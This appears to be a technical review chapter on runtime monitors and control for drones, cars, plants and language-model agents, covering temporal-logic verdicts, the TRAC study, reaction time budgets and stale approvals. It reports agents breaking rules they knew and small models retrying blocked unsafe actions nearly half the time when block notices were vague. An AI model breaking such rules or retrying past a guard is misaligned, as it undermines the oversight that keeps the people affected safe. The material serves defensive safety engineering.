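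A weakness of all these monitors is that they can flag unfamiliar inputs that are harmless. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Dutta, 2025) makes this its main objection to the approach. Even a real perception error may not matter. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. Making an emergency stop for every unfamiliar image would create new dangers.

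The evidence for these monitors is also thin. Cheng and colleagues criticise their own demonstration because clothing was the only kind of unfamiliar input, and success with clothing is little evidence of success with snow or glare. They also warn against assuming that neuron values follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the average, but for an arbitrary distribution only about 89% are guaranteed to. A monitor that flags values outside that range might therefore flag as many as one familiar input in nine.

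### How label errors add up

Suppose a labelling function makes a mistake at 1% of steps, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that it labels 100 steps correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one wrong label is about 63%. If the rule uses five facts, each with its own 1% error rate, those 100 steps need 500 labels, and the chance of at least one error is over 99%.

The effect of a wrong reading depends on the rule. With *always inside_fence*, a single false "outside" makes the monitor report a violation that no later reading can undo. If the rule is *eventually paid*, a single false "paid" permanently satisfies it, and the monitor stops checking for the real payment. Other wrong readings don't change the verdict.

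In practice, mistakes are seldom independent. A language model that misreads a certain phrase will probably misread it every time. Errors then cluster in fewer runs, so the 63% figure overstates how many runs contain one. The usual remedy, waiting for the same label twice in a row, also works less well. With independent errors, the chance of two consecutive wrong labels in 100 steps is only about 1%, but when the same phrase causes the same mistake each time, a second label adds little. Waiting also delays the response by a step and makes the monitor miss any violation that lasts only one step.

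A second monitor that extracts its facts differently offers better protection. In one of Ferrando's tests, the monitor for the order of events let a report through because it received a label that wrongly described the report as free of secrets. A second monitor searched the text itself, found the secret and blocked the report. More theoretical work examines which rules a monitor can still check when observations may change before reaching it. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson and Logan, 2026) develops a logic for stating and proving such results.

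### Three verdicts, and rules that never get one

Once the labels are in place, the monitor has to compare a finite trace with a rule about an unlimited future. The standard solution is to consider every way the trace could continue. If no continuation would satisfy the rule, the verdict is "violated". If all of them would, it is "satisfied". Otherwise, it is "not yet decided". *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) proves that under this definition, a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" never changes.

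The table applies Bollig's classification of formulas to rules for a drone.

| Rule | Can a finite trace violate it? | Can a finite trace satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay inside the fence | Yes | No |
| Eventually land | No | Yes |
| Stay on the ground until the signal is good, and get a good signal | Yes | Yes |
| Keep returning to base forever | No | No |
| At some point, land and never fly again | No | No |

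The first three rules are "monitorable", which means that whatever the trace so far, some continuation would settle the verdict. A particular flight may still end without a final verdict. If a drone has obeyed its fence for ten years, the result for the first rule is still "not yet decided", which an operator should read as "no violation so far".

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the last two rules. The drone may stop returning to base after a thousand returns, or start returning after a month away. Adding a deadline fixes this, as it did for the unpaid invoice.

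Engineers usually discard rules that are not monitorable, but Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) show in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* that a monitor can sometimes check them in part. For example, one of Bollig's formulas, *(next p) or (always eventually p)*, is permanently satisfied if p is true at the second step. If p is false at that step, the rule holds only if p keeps recurring forever, which no later event can settle. A useful monitor would then report that no verdict will ever come, so that nobody keeps waiting for one.

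A monitor can reach a verdict earlier if it uses knowledge about the system. Suppose engineers know that a machine will send either a success message or an error message, and never both. Without this knowledge, a monitor checking the rule "no error message, ever" stays undecided until an error appears. With it, the monitor can report "satisfied" as soon as the success message arrives. This works only if the engineers are right about the machine.

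A guarantee that a monitor will eventually detect a fault may also be of little practical use, because it may set no limit on how long detection takes. Bollig describes a system in which a hidden fault always leads to a visible signal, but the system can run normally for any length of time before the signal appears.

### Formula progression

The definition of the three verdicts refers to infinitely many continuations, which a program cannot check one by one. Alamdari and colleagues use a method called formula progression instead. After each step, the program rewrites the rule into a new one that states what the rest of the trace must do:

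- A plain fact, such as *landed*, becomes "true" or "false".
- *Next p* becomes *p*.
- *Always p* becomes whatever *p* still requires, and *always p*.
- *Eventually p* becomes whatever *p* still requires, or *eventually p*.
- *p until q* becomes whatever *q* still requires, or else whatever *p* still requires together with *p until q*.

The program then simplifies the result. If only "true" is left, the trace has satisfied the rule, and if only "false" is left, the trace has violated it. Otherwise, the verdict is still open.

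One of the study's rules requires an agent in a cooking game to examine an item in the step after taking it. The formula is *always (take implies next examine)*, shortened to R in the table.

| Step | Action | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the drawer | R | Not yet decided |
| 2 | Take the knife | *examine* and R | Not yet decided |
| 3 | Examine the knife | R | Not yet decided |
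| 4 | Take the apple | *examine* and R | Not yet decided |
| 5 | Slice the apple | false | Violated |

At step 1 the agent takes nothing, so the rule carries over unchanged. At step 2 *take* is true, so *next examine* applies and becomes *examine*, which the agent must satisfy at step 3. It does, and the requirement is removed. At step 5 *examine* is false, which makes the whole formula false.

The part of the rule that remains after each step is short and readable. After step 4, it means "examine something now, and keep following the rule". A program can translate this formula into plain English and add it to the agent's next prompt. The monitor also saves every step that changed the formula, here steps 2 to 5, as evidence for the verdict.

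Progression can make the formula grow exponentially with the length of the trace unless the formula is simplified. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, report that simplifying at every step keeps the formula manageable for most practical rules. Their computer-checked proof shows that progression gives exactly the right verdicts if the simplifier recognises every formula that must be true or cannot be true.

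Ordinary simplifiers can be late to detect that a formula's outcome is already settled. For example, *(next p) or (next not p)* is bound to be true, but a simple program detects this only after one more step. Combining the verdicts of the two parts doesn't help, because each part on its own is undecided.

If its labels are correct, a simple progression monitor never gives a wrong verdict, but it can give one late. The care robot's rules on calling for help conflict, for example, so a violation is unavoidable once the smoke detector sounds. A monitor with a basic simplifier would report the violation only when the robot made the forbidden call or the deadline passed. Alamdari and colleagues accept this limitation and cite earlier research finding that such cases are rare in real specifications. That is probably true of single rules, but conflicts between rules are a common mistake.

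### Compiled automata

The traditional alternative is to compile the rule into an automaton before the system starts. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of facts. The rule about taking and examining needs only three states: nothing outstanding, examination due, and violated.

*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) outlines the standard construction. A program builds one automaton for the rule and another for its negation, then combines them into a single machine whose states are each labelled with one of the three verdicts. Because the program examines all possible futures in advance, the machine reports each verdict at the earliest possible step. For the care robot, it would report the violation as soon as the smoke detector sounded. At runtime, each step requires only one table lookup.

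The disadvantage is that a compiled rule can be very large. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives a worst-case size that is doubly exponential in the length of the rule. Taken literally, this means about 65,000 states for a rule of length 4 and over 4 billion for a rule of length 5. Most practical rules need far fewer, but engineers have to compile a rule to find out how many states it needs.

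An automaton suits a flight computer, where the rules are fixed and each check must finish within a known time. Progression suits software agents, whose rules change often, because an operator can add or remove a rule without compiling anything. The monitor can also report which rule the agent broke and how.

### Predicting violations

If the violation is itself the harm, as when money leaves an account, even immediate detection is too late. A predictive monitor instead estimates the chance of a violation within the next k steps and triggers a response when the estimate passes a threshold.

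For a language-model agent, Alamdari and colleagues estimate the chance of a violation by sampling. The monitor has the model generate several possible k-step continuations from the current point and runs progression on each one. If 4 of 20 continuations end in a violation, the estimate is 20%, and a monitor with a 10% threshold would intervene.

A small sample often misses rare violations. If the true chance of a violation is 10%, five samples will contain none 59% of the time, and getting that figure below 1% takes 44 samples. With k at 3, 44 samples require 132 model outputs before each real action, which may take too long or cost too much. The sampled continuations also contain only the agent's own outputs, with blanks in place of the environment's replies, so the method will be weakest where a violation depends on how a customer replies or what a tool returns.

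For physical systems, engineers can forecast a measured quantity instead. Sharifi and colleagues studied an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. Their safety metric is the distance from the centreline minus 5, so zero or more is a violation. A neural network forecasts this metric from its recent values, the camera system's outputs and conditions such as the angle of the sun. The forecast is a range of possible values with their probabilities, and the monitor acts on the high end of the range. If the middle forecast puts the aircraft 4.2 metres from the centreline but there is a 5% chance that it will be 5.3 metres or more away, a cautious monitor raises the alarm.

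In simulations of the aircraft and a self-driving car, a type of forecasting network called the Temporal Fusion Transformer most accurately predicted imminent violations, meaning those expected within the minimum time needed to react. Longer forecasts give more time to react, but networks that predict one step at a time can build up large errors because each prediction feeds into the next.

Lin and Dutta deal with forecasting errors in unfamiliar conditions. Their monitor forecasts a vehicle's path and checks it against a rule in signal temporal logic. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a safety allowance from the size of earlier forecasting errors. Suppose 95% of earlier forecasts of the margin by which the vehicle meets the rule were off by 0.6 metres or less. A forecast margin of 0.4 metres is then too small to rely on, and the monitor raises an alarm. Lin and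 Dutta use an adaptive version that keeps updating the allowance, so it grows when the forecasts get worse. In two case studies with model and simulated racing cars, the monitor caught most collisions in good time while limiting the extra false alarms that such caution causes.

Ferrando (2025) suggests in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that language models could supply the forecasts. For example, a model trained on driving logs might infer that a car is likely to brake when a pedestrian stands near a crossing. If the predictions are unreliable, the monitor would ignore them and return to ordinary three-valued verdicts. The paper reports no experiments, and the monitor would need some way to recognise an unreliable prediction while there is still time to react. Querying a large model may also be too slow for use in a moving car.

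### The TRAC study

Alamdari and colleagues combined these methods in a family of algorithms called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). The basic version labels each step, progresses the rule and reports a verdict. A violation is permanent, so one wrong label could end monitoring of that rule. A second version therefore restarts the rule after every final verdict. A third version adds prediction and intervention.

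The researchers proved that, in the basic version, no later behaviour can undo a report that a rule has been violated or satisfied. The proof assumes a perfect labelling function, which never assigns a false fact or omits a relevant one, and no language model in the study met that condition.

#### TRAC against language models as judges

The first experiment compared TRAC with the common practice of asking a language model to check the log against the rules. The logs came from agents in three text-based environments. In Trucks, an agent planned how to deliver 20 packages under 27 rules, such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1". In TextWorld, it cooked a meal under four rules, and in ScienceWorld it measured a temperature under five. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them.

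Some judges received only the log and the rules, some also received examples of compliance and violation, and some received the correct facts for every step as well. TRAC used a language model only to label the facts. The researchers scored each method over 40 runs with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most violations and raises few false alarms.

TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small labelling model, Qwen 2.5 7B, it did better than much larger models working as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges the correct facts did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was with the order and timing of events. This is good evidence for using a language model to recognise each event and a small conventional program to track the sequence.

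| Labelling model | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

These are the shares of facts that each model labelled correctly. In Trucks, every model mislabelled more than a fifth of the facts, so using a larger model did not solve the problem. TRAC still beat the judges, perhaps because many of the errors concerned facts that did not affect a verdict. But a company could hardly rely on a monitor whose labels were wrong that often. In a setting like Trucks, it would do better to take the facts directly from the software that records the deliveries.

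The scoring may also have favoured TRAC somewhat, because the researchers defined the correct answers as those TRAC itself gives when it has perfect labels and restarts a rule after each violation. For example, if a rule lets an agent load a package at most once and the agent loads it three times, the second loading is a violation and restarts the rule, so the third counts as a permitted first loading. A judge that reported the third loading as another violation would lose points for a reasonable answer.

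#### Where the judges fail

A second set of experiments tested only the judges, on artificial traces with lines such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The facts were trivial to recognise, and the events were random, so a model could not guess what would come next. The simple rule required event A and, later, event B. The complex rule branched repeatedly and allowed 16 sequences of events. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

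The researchers first varied the gap between the events from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance, while the strongest models remained accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models lost accuracy too.

The same pattern appeared when the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and when each step described more objects. Neither more careful wording nor adding the temporal logic formula reliably helped. If the labels are correct, a progression monitor has none of these problems, because it keeps each duty in the formula for as many steps as necessary.

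All the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well judge longer traces correctly. The researchers also gave the judges no tools. A model that can run code could write a short program to check the sequence, but that program would itself be a conventional monitor.

#### Interventions

The third experiment tested whether prediction could prevent violations. The agents delivered five packages, cooked a meal from four or five ingredients, or mixed paints to make a particular colour. At every step, the monitor estimated the chance that the agent would break each rule within the next three steps. When the estimate passed the threshold, the monitor used one of three interventions:

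- Resampling generated five possible outputs and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Prompting added the remaining part of the threatened rule to the agent's instructions, in plain English, and told the agent to double-check its response.
- Model substitution took the next action from a copy of the same model that had instructions to follow the rules and no instructions about the task.

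Across 40 runs per method, every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of the interventions, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. The size of the improvement varied, and no single intervention was best everywhere. Requiring only one of the three to work is a generous standard, because a company doesn't know in advance which one will work and would need to test all three on its own agent before choosing.

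According to the appendices, the agents ran at a temperature of 0.2, but the monitor sampled their possible futures at 0.8. Temperature controls how random a language model's outputs are, so the estimates described a more erratic agent than the one running. This may help expose rare violations, but an estimate of 20% does not mean that the real agent would break the rule one time in five. Anyone who adopts the method should set the threshold by comparing predictions with what the agent does.

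## Working out how fast the reaction must be

A warning that comes three steps before a violation is useful only if the system can react within three steps. Engineers check this by comparing how long the reaction takes with how long the danger takes to become harm. The time budget is the longest time a reaction may take, counted from the start of the dangerous condition, and still prevent the harm. A reaction has five parts, which together have to fit inside the budget:

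```
sensing + detection + decision + actuation + reaching a safe state
    < time from dangerous condition to harm
```

Sensing lasts until a sensor delivers the first reading that shows the danger, and detection lasts until the monitor has enough readings for a verdict. Decision is the choice of response. Actuation is the delay before the brakes, valve or software begin the response. The system then needs time to reach a safe state, in which it can remain without unacceptable risk.

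Reaction time is measured from when the danger begins, which may be well before the alarm. If a monitor takes ten seconds to detect a problem, those ten seconds count towards the time limit, however well the system responds afterwards. Engineers also have to use the longest time each part can take. If a decision usually takes 0.2 seconds but sometimes takes 2 seconds, they have to allow 2 seconds for it.

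### Deadlines in cars and industrial plants

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls this time limit the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault in such a system to a possible hazardous event, so engineers must use the worst situation. If a steering fault could cause a collision after two seconds on a straight road but after half a second in a bend, the interval is half a second. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together take less time than that.

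The end of the interval is harder to establish than the start. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but according to the same paper, they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. In the steering example, one engineer might choose the moment the car crosses the lane marking, and another the moment it can no longer avoid oncoming traffic. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that the standard requires engineers to divide the interval into parts but gives very little guidance on how.

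Learned systems raise a further problem because the definition measures time from a fault, and a neural network can miss a pedestrian in camera images while every component works as designed. The monitor's designer then has to measure from the first frame in which the network should have detected the pedestrian.

In industrial plants, the corresponding term is "process safety time". EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* follows the standard IEC 61508 in defining it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes the car and plant terms as similar.

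A plant's automatic protection usually acts when a measurement reaches a set value, the trip point. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) therefore divides the process safety time into the time before the trip point and the time left to respond. Suppose the pressure in a vessel starts to rise from 10 bar by half a bar a minute, and the vessel's design limit is 16 bar. The pressure reaches the limit after 12 minutes, which is the process safety time. With a trip point at 14 bar, 8 minutes pass before the protection acts, and 4 remain. Lowering the trip point to 12 bar leaves 8 minutes, but the plant will then also shut down during harmless fluctuations that peak at 13 bar.

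A supplier's figure for response time may cover only part of the reaction. *Configuring the safety program*, a Siemens manual for plant controllers, defines response time as the time from the detection of an input signal to the change in the linked output signal, which excludes the time the valve then takes to move. Siemens tells users to always assume the maximum response time. In a podcast, the consultancy Kenexis says process safety time is only partly helpful for setting equipment requirements, and describes work on a more direct term, "maximum equipment response time".

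Equipment can also slow with age, especially valves handling fluids that leave deposits. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* recommends a design that still meets the process safety time at the end of the equipment's service period. A valve that closes in 10 seconds when new and slows by a second a year will need 20 seconds after ten years, and the slowing may accelerate. *Interlock System Response Time*, a forum post on Instrumentation Tools, suggests completing the whole action within half the process safety time, because engineers can only estimate that time roughly. This is a rule of thumb, but some reserve is necessary.

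### A drone approaching its fence

Suppose a drone flies straight towards its fence at 15 metres per second. Its monitor receives a position every 0.1 seconds and raises the alarm after three consecutive readings beyond an alarm line inside the fence. How far inside the fence should that line be?

| Part of the reaction | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and detection (three readings) | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
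| Decision | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Actuation | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 3 s | 22.5 m |
| Total | 3.55 s | 30.75 m |

The 0.3 seconds is the worst case, in which the drone crosses the line just after a reading. Until the brakes take effect, the drone covers its speed multiplied by the delay. The braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration, so the full formula is:

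```
alarm distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)
               = 15 × 0.55     + 225 / 10
               = 30.75 m
```

The alarm line must therefore be about 31 metres inside the fence. A real design would add the largest likely position error and an allowance for a tailwind.

At full speed, the drone would cover those 31 metres in about 2 seconds, yet the reaction takes 3.55 seconds. The inequality at the start of this section does not fit this case because it assumes that the danger keeps approaching at the same rate until the reaction is complete, whereas a braking drone slows down. While braking, it moves at half its initial speed on average, so 3 seconds of braking cover only as much distance as 1.5 seconds of normal flight. For moving vehicles, engineers should therefore compare distances. The plain sum of times is right when a reaction has no effect until it is complete,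 as when a program has to cancel a payment.

If a language model makes the decision and takes 2 seconds instead of 0.05, the delay before braking rises to 2.5 seconds. The drone covers 37.5 metres in that time, and the alarm distance becomes 60 metres. In a square area 200 metres wide, moving the alarm line from 31 metres to 60 reduces the share of the area free for normal flight from 48% to 16%. The operator could keep the line at 31 metres by limiting the drone to 9 metres per second, but it would usually be better to have a simple program brake immediately and let the language model choose the next step once the drone has stopped.

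### Why the deadline depends on the setting

Speed has a large effect because the braking distance grows with its square. The table uses the same drone and delays as above.

| Speed | Alarm distance, 0.05-second decision | Alarm distance, 2-second decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 15 m |
| 10 m/s | 16 m | 35 m |
| 15 m/s | 31 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s | 107 m | 165 m |

With the fast decision, doubling the speed from 15 to 30 metres per second more than triples the stopping distance. At 5 metres per second, braking takes only 2.5 metres, so most of the stopping distance comes from the delay, and the slow decision nearly triples the total.

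If an action can be undone, the deadline for responding is the moment it becomes permanent. When an agent moves a file to a recycle bin that is emptied every 30 days, there are up to 30 days to restore it. If the agent deletes the file permanently, the check must finish before the deletion starts.

A person can be part of the reaction only if there is time to notice the alarm, understand it and act. The drone's two seconds are too short to rely on a person, but the operators of the pressure vessel have several minutes. PTQ's diagram shows an alarm before the automatic trip, which gives operators a chance to correct the problem without a shutdown. In NASA's Safeguard, the autopilot similarly gets a warning before a separate mechanism ends the flight.

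Where to set the alarm line also depends on how much harm reacting too early would do. Slowing a drone down only delays it by a few seconds, so the line for that response can lie well inside the fence, even if many harmless approaches cross it. Cutting power to the motors may destroy the drone and injure someone below, so the line for that response should lie only as far inside the fence as the calculation requires.

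### More readings mean fewer false alarms and more delay

The drone's monitor waits for three readings because one reading may be wrong. Suppose each reading has a 1% chance of falsely placing the drone beyond the alarm line, and the errors are independent.

| Consecutive readings required | Average time between false alarms | Distance covered while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 1.5 m |
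| 2 | 17 minutes | 3 m |
| 3 | 28 hours | 4.5 m |
| 4 | 117 days | 6 m |

Each further reading requires only another 1.5 metres and would make false alarms about a hundred times rarer if position errors were independent. The benefit is smaller in practice because these errors tend to cluster, as label errors do.

Requiring three consecutive readings can also delay detection beyond the 0.3 seconds in the budget. If the monitor correctly places the drone beyond the line in 95% of readings, the first three are all correct only 86% of the time. Otherwise the count starts again. A better rule might require three of the last four readings. It would detect the drone within 0.4 seconds 98.6% of the time, but the drone could travel another 1.5 metres before detection, and there would be about three times as many false alarms.

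The same choice applies to camera systems. Cheng and colleagues describe a car whose perception system processes 10 frames a second and stops detecting an object ahead. By the time the monitor registers the error, even full braking may not prevent a collision. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 2 metres for every extra frame the monitor waits for.

### Measuring how early an alarm comes

Lead time is the time between a monitor's alarm and the harm or violation it warns of. Test scores often leave it out, so an alarm counts as correct even if it comes a moment before a crash.

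*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) examined how much this matters. Its monitor, MarMot, checks a neural network that steers a vehicle using camera images. MarMot alters each image in a way that should change the steering predictably. For example, mirroring the image should reverse the steering angle. The network processes both versions, and a large mismatch with the expected change suggests that its steering is unreliable. To avoid alarms over one odd frame, MarMot combines the mismatch scores from the last 10 images, about a second of driving.

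The researchers recorded a small rover on two indoor tracks. In some runs they made it leave the track by disturbing the camera images with effects such as fog or blur, and in others by using a badly trained network. They then calculated how good the alarms would be if each had to come at least 10 or 20 frames (1 or 2 seconds) before the rover left the track. Their measure combined the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures detected, across all alarm thresholds.

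The quality of MarMot and all the rival monitors fell sharply for the disturbed images. For the badly trained networks, MarMot's quality hardly changed, even when the alarm had to come 40 frames earlier. The difference probably comes from the time available. The rover left the track about 5 to 7 seconds after an image disturbance began, but stayed on it for 20 to 40 seconds on average with the badly trained networks.

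In a third set of runs, the researchers placed obstacles on the track or covered its lines. When they required alarms 6 seconds ahead, every monitor's score dropped to zero because in most runs the disturbance had not yet begun. This problem can be solved by making the reaction faster, but not by improving the monitor.

MarMot's mirroring check detected every failure of the badly trained networks, but on the first track it also raised false alarms in half the laps where a milder image disturbance did no harm. In simulated rain, fog and snow, a rival called SelfOracle did better than MarMot, and several other monitors got worse quickly when they had to warn more than about 2 seconds ahead. Anyone choosing a monitor should therefore compare candidates at the lead time their system needs. The researchers tested alarm quality on recordings, so these results do not show whether an alarm would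 have stopped the rover in time.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, measure the alarm against the start of the failure instead. Their monitor reads the internal activity of a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. For each failure it detects, they calculate:

```
detection lag = (time the failure began − time of the alarm) / length of the run
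```

Despite the name, a positive lag means the alarm came early. If a failure begins 20 seconds into a 50-second run and the alarm comes at 22 seconds, the lag is −0.04. In simulated household tasks, the monitor's average lag was between +0.02 and +0.08, so on average its alarms came slightly before the failures. A monitor tested for comparison averaged −0.27 in one setting, which would be almost 14 seconds late on a 50-second run.

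These averages leave out the failures a monitor missed, and early alarms can cancel out late ones. The start times are also approximate. An AI model, GPT-5.2, marked them on video, and four human raters agreed with 91% of its choices but allowed small differences in timing. Such differences could matter because the average lag was only a few hundredths of a run. The researchers also set the alarm thresholds to allow false alarms in up to 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs, which would be too many for a response as disruptive as an emergency stop.

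Park and colleagues also report a "time-weighted accuracy", which gives more credit for detecting a failure when more of the run remains. This can reward premature alarms. If a robot drops a cup 80% of the way through a run, an immediate alarm earns 0.2 for that failure, but an alarm at 10%, before anything has gone wrong, earns 0.9. Someone with a time budget instead needs the share of all failures, including missed ones, in which the alarm left enough seconds to complete the reaction.

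The delay also includes the monitor's own computing time. Park and colleagues compared their monitor with a vision-language model that watched the robot on video. The model was less accurate and took 2.3 seconds per step, against 0.001 seconds for the monitor. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a correct safety decision may have no effect if it comes too late in a situation that develops within milliseconds.

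### Approvals that expire before use

A slow check can also be out of date by the time the system acts, because conditions may change during, say, the 2 seconds a language model takes to approve an action. Security engineers call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often a delay changes whether an action is permissible. They tested five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change: a wireless sensor network, a tuner for cloud computing, an online marketplace, an object-detection service and a job dispatcher. The researchers applied a fixed rule to each proposed action to determine whether it was permissible, then applied the same rule to the same action under the conditions eight steps later. In a system that updates every 0.25 seconds, eight steps is a 2-second delay.

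The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases for the job dispatcher and 48.4% for the sensor network. Some of these actions went from forbidden to permissible, which is a missed opportunity but not a danger. Cutting the delay from eight steps to one would have reduced the share of changed verdicts from 32.7% to 16.5% in the marketplace, but would have made almost no difference in the sensor network, where about 48% of verdicts had already changed after one step.

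Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval an expiry time, based on how close the system is to its limit and how fast it has been changing:

```
steps valid = margin / average recent change per step

new average = 0.1 × latest change + 0.9 × previous average
```

The margin is the distance to the limit. The rule also caps the number of steps, and it sets a minimum for the average change so that a briefly still signal does not produce a very long approval. The approval's age counts from when the system took the reading, because conditions start to change then. If the approval is too old when the system is ready to act, or no margin is left, a fallback takes over.

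Suppose a sensor network may lose at most 10% of its data packets and is now losing 6%, so its margin is 4 percentage points. If the loss has been changing by an average of 0.4 points a step, an approval is valid for 10 steps, and the system can still use it after eight. If the average change is 1 point, the approval expires after four steps, so the system blocks the action if eight have passed.

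The researchers looked at actions that were permissible when checked and that the system then used. Without the expiry rule, between 3.4% and 24.7% of them were no longer permissible eight steps later, depending on the system. With the rule, the range was 0 to 1.8%.

A rule that blocked nearly everything could also produce low figures, so it matters how much blocking hurts performance. Shraga and colleagues report this only for the sensor network, and they give an overall performance score instead of a count of blocked actions. The score was −960 both with and without the rule, perhaps because the fallback did little harm in this network. Two simpler methods did worse. Looking only at the margin scored −1,050, and rejecting every approval above a fixed age scored −1,200. The researchers warn that doing nothing, or holding the previous setting, is not automatically safe in other systems.

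The rule is an estimate and can fail when conditions change suddenly. Suppose the average change is 0.4 points and packet loss then jumps by 3 points in one step, leaving a margin of 4 points. The average rises only to 0.66, so the rule allows six more steps, but at the new pace the network would pass its limit within two. The rule also needs a limit that engineers can express as a single number.

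The main test also used approvals from the fixed rule instead of a language model, so every approval was correct when the system issued it. A separate test on the sensor network used approvals from four language models. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approved actions were impermissible eight steps later, but these figures include both approvals that had expired and approvals that were wrong from the start. The researchers did not apply their expiry rule to these approvals.

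### When a change does not matter

Some guards avoid outdated approvals by blocking an action whenever the data behind it has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows how many harmless actions this can stop. In the paper's example, an agent reads that a set of data has passed validation and proposes to release it. Before the agent acts, another program updates an audit field in the same record. The record has changed, but releasing the data is still safe. If the other program had recorded a failed validation instead, the guard would have to stop the release.

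The researchers compared three guards on 16 database operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting access.

| Guard | When it blocks the action | Share of harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Global guard | Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Version guard | The record the agent read has changed | 80% |
| Condition guard | The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% |

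In these tests, none of the guards allowed an unsafe action, while 45.5% of actions were unsafe without a guard. The 80% figure comes from the design of the test, in which four out of five harmless changes altered the record the agent had read. That proportion will differ in other databases.

The condition guard's advantage depends on a complete specification. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that its rules did not cover, such as an approval that had since expired, the condition guard let the unsafe action through every time. The version guard stopped three of the five because those hazards happened to change the record. For a rare and irreversible action, it may be reasonable to block some harmless requests to protect against conditions nobody thought to specify.

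The condition guard also leaves almost no time between check and action, because the database does both in a single operation that typically takes 0.19 milliseconds. Checking first and writing separately was no safer than having no guard when the researchers made a change fall between the two steps, though at most 0.2% of actions were unsafe when changes came at random times.

A single operation can protect only the data it covers. In one test, an agent deleted a file while another program was adding a reference to it in a different table. Checking for references as part of the deletion did not help when the two operations overlapped. The researchers had to make both programs lock the file's record first, which raised the typical deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

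A drone cannot use the same solution, because it keeps moving for 3 seconds after the final check while it brakes. Physical systems therefore need a margin or a forecast, as in the drone calculation and Shraga and colleagues' expiry rule. Software that can check the conditions at the moment of the action does not need to estimate how long an approval will last.

Version guards also need a reliable record of what the agent read. In 44% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version number from the one it had been shown. Across three models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions when the guard relied on version numbers supplied by the models, but none did when the surrounding software recorded the numbers.

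After a block, the agent may try again. The researchers tested this with four small models in cases where any retry would be unsafe. When the block notice stated only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried 48.2% of the time. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried 1.6% of the time.

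## Choosing the automatic response

When a drone approaches its fence, a monitor can log the approach, alert the pilot, limit the speed, order a hover, land the drone or cut the motors. Each response prevents some harm but may also cause some. The table lists the usual responses in order of force. Handing over to a person comes last because it ends automatic control altogether.

| Response | When it suits | How it can do harm |
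|---|---|---|
| Record | People can repair the damage later, or engineers are still trying out the rule | The damage grows until someone reads the log |
| Warn | A person or another controller has time to act | Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore it |
| Delay | The action is merely early, or a check needs more time | The action may miss a deadline or rest on old data |
| Block | Doing nothing is safe | A task may end halfway, with money taken and nothing delivered |
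| Modify | A weaker version of the action is safe, such as a lower speed | The weaker version may not do the job |
| Substitute | Engineers know a safe action for every situation | The controller may keep planning as if its own action had happened |
| Switch to a fallback | The main controller seems faulty | The fallback may be unable to recover from the state it inherits |
| Stop | The system can stay stopped without danger | A drone with stopped motors falls on whatever is below |
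| Hand over to a person | The decision needs judgement, and there is time for it | The person may be unprepared |

Engineers can start a new rule at the top of the table and count how often a stronger response would have been triggered. The developers of Safeguard did this in their last series of flights, where the unit only recorded its decisions. TRAC's interventions for language-model agents belong in the middle of the table because resampling and model substitution replace the next action, and the added prompt is a warning to the agent.

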